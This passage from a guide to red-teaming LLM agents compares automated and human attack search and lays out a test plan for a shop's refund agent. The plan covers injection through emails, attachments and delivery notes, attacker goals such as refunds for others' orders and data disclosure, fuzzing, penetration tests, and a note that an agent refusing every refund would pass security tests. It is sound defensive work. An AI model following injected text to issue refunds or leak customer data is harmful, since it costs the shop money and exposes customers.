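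On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of cases and human testers succeeded in all of them. The search resembled a fuzzer in that it kept the better prompts and had a language model suggest mutations. The human result comes from a competition with more than 500 participants, and a scenario counted as a success if anyone succeeded. This result shows that a large group can find attacks that a program misses, but not that one hired tester would. A company also can't hold such a competition after every change to a prompt.

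*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on Crucible, a platform of AI security challenges. Purely automated approaches had a success rate of 76.9%, compared with 63.1% for approaches that mixed automation with manual work. Automation did better in most types of challenge. However, users chose their own methods, so some of the difference may reflect who decided to automate.

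The two results are compatible if people are better at finding new ideas and programs are better at working through the variations. Nasr and colleagues similarly credit most new attacks in computer security as a whole to human ingenuity, except in simple search problems such as fuzzing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* also recommends combining creative manual attacks with systematic automation.

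*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes one way of combining these methods. Manual red-teaming takes a lot of work, and it is hard to produce varied attacks and label them correctly with automated methods. The researchers therefore made a public game in which players try to get a password out of a model. Players supply varied attacks, and whether they get the password shows whether an attack worked. The fuzzer PROMPTFUZZ got its seeds in much the same way, from the game Tensor Trust.

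### A worked plan for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' mail, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It can refund up to $100 on its own, and an employee has to approve anything larger. All the figures in this plan are invented.

The threat model sets out who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Anyone can write to the shop, open an account and place a small order. An attacker can try many times but can't see the agent's prompt or logs. Hostile text can enter through the body of an email, an attached document or a delivery note, which a courier can add to the order record. Following Microsoft's advice, the team starts with the damage an attack could do and chooses 12 goals.

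| Harm | Three attacker goals | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of money | A refund for somebody else's order; a refund above $100 without approval; a second refund for one item | Compare the test payments with the orders |
| Disclosure | Another customer's address; another customer's order history; the developer's prompt | Search outgoing mail and requests for canaries |
| Unauthorised changes | Redirect a parcel; change an account's email address; delete a complaint | Compare the database before and after |
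| Misuse of the agent | Save a false note that affects later cases; send mail to a stranger; cause more than 50 model calls | Check memory, mail and usage logs |

Developers should begin with tests that don't need a model. They can call the refund function directly with another customer's order number or a negative amount, or send it two identical requests at the same moment. These tests run in seconds and give the same result each time.

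The fuzzer then tests all 12 goals through each of the three entry points. At 100 runs for each of the 36 combinations, the campaign has 3,600 runs. For each combination, the team could use 70 runs to search for attacks with different techniques, guided by the log of tool calls, and 30 to repeat the most promising attack. Even if all 100 runs were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

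If a run takes 40 seconds and costs 10 cents, the campaign costs $360 and takes 40 hours, or four hours on ten copies of the agent. The model that writes the attacks costs extra. The team should also run a few hundred ordinary customer emails, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass the security tests.

The penetration test covers weaknesses that rewording an email can't expose. Two testers spend a week with the source code and an ordinary customer account. They check whether someone can forge a customer's sender address, whether the program that opens attachments is out of date, and whether the agent's payment key can do more than issue refunds. They also try to combine the fuzzer's findings. Jannawar explains that two of the risks on OWASP's 2025 list, a compromised supply chain and poisoned training data, can't be tested with prompts alone because they arise before the application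 runs. To test for excessive agency, a tester needs the log of tool calls as well as the agent's answers.

The red team gets few instructions beyond a goal, such as obtaining $5,000 in refunds within two weeks without the fraud department noticing. It might open 50 accounts and claim $100 from each with a plausible complaint. Each refund could follow the agent's rules, so the fuzzer's oracle would report no failure. The exercise would show whether anyone notices the pattern and whether employees approve larger refunds too easily.

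### From findings to repairs and reruns

Suppose the fuzzer reports failures in 216 of the 3,600 runs. The team discards 26 because the test database still contained changes from earlier runs. The remaining failures are 150 refunds for somebody else's order and 40 disclosures of another customer's address. All 190 are possible because neither the refund tool nor the lookup tool checks that the order belongs to the person who sent the mail.

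The developers add the check to both tools and take the customer's identity from the login record, so the model can't supply it. They test the fix by calling the tools directly, then repeat the 190 attacks. Any that still work have another cause.

The team should record this cause along with the prompts. In *Agent Hacks Agent*, Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026) argue that a stored attack is a weak finding because it may have worked for reasons specific to the test. Their system also records the condition that made the attack possible and what result would disprove that explanation. On new tasks, with one attempt and no further search, attacks based on its records succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than those based on the best comparable system's records. For the shop, the team should record that the agent could refund an order that didn't belong to the sender. A tester can check for this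 in any future version, even if the old prompts no longer work.

How much the team repeats depends on what has changed:

- After a change of model, it repeats all 3,600 runs and the ordinary emails. This includes a replacement that the provider makes without asking.
- After a change to the developer's prompt, it also repeats everything, because new wording can affect any of the goals.
- After a change to the refund tool, it repeats the direct tests and the three goals that concern refunds. With three entry points and 100 runs each, that is 900 runs.
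- After adding a tool, it first extends the threat model, since the new tool may create goals that weren't on the list.

The shop can save another penetration test for larger changes, such as a new payment system or giving the agent access to staff mail.

### Test accounts, isolation and disclosure

The system's owner should authorise testing in writing before it starts. The testers on Mondaq also first agree which accounts and data they may use, which actions they may not take, when to stop and whom to tell about an urgent finding. Testers of the refund agent should stop if a real customer's record appears, money leaves the test account or the agent reaches a machine outside the test.

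Jannawar recommends an isolated environment with the same configuration as the live one but separate data and logs. The shop would fill it with invented customers, connect it to the payment provider's test mode and use a mail server that delivers only to test addresses. The agent would get its own keys with low spending limits. The shop should reset the database and the agent's memory after each run, because one successful attack could otherwise affect the next test.

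Replacing the tools with harmless imitations, as NVISO's consultant did, is enough to find out whether the model generates a request for a forbidden action. But an imitation of the refund tool would have hidden the missing check, so the later tests should run the shop's real code with fake money.

The red team can't work entirely in an isolated test environment, because it also tests the fraud department. It could use invented customers in the live shop, with a limit on total refunds and a few managers who know about the exercise and can stop it. The shop also needs to confirm that its contracts with the payment provider and the model provider permit these tests.

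Flaws in the shop's own code go to its developers. If the cause lies in a supplier's product, the testers should report it privately and agree on a publication date that gives the supplier time to fix it. Trail of Bits withheld the product names when this failed. Dreadnode published malicious code and other dangerous output from Llama Scout word for word, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he hadn't coordinated with Meta beforehand. A public report can usually explain the cause, the conditions and the repair without including a working attack.

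The full report to the shop also needs protection, since it contains the attacks that worked and may contain real credentials. The shop should replace any key or password the testers obtained, even if they have deleted their copies.
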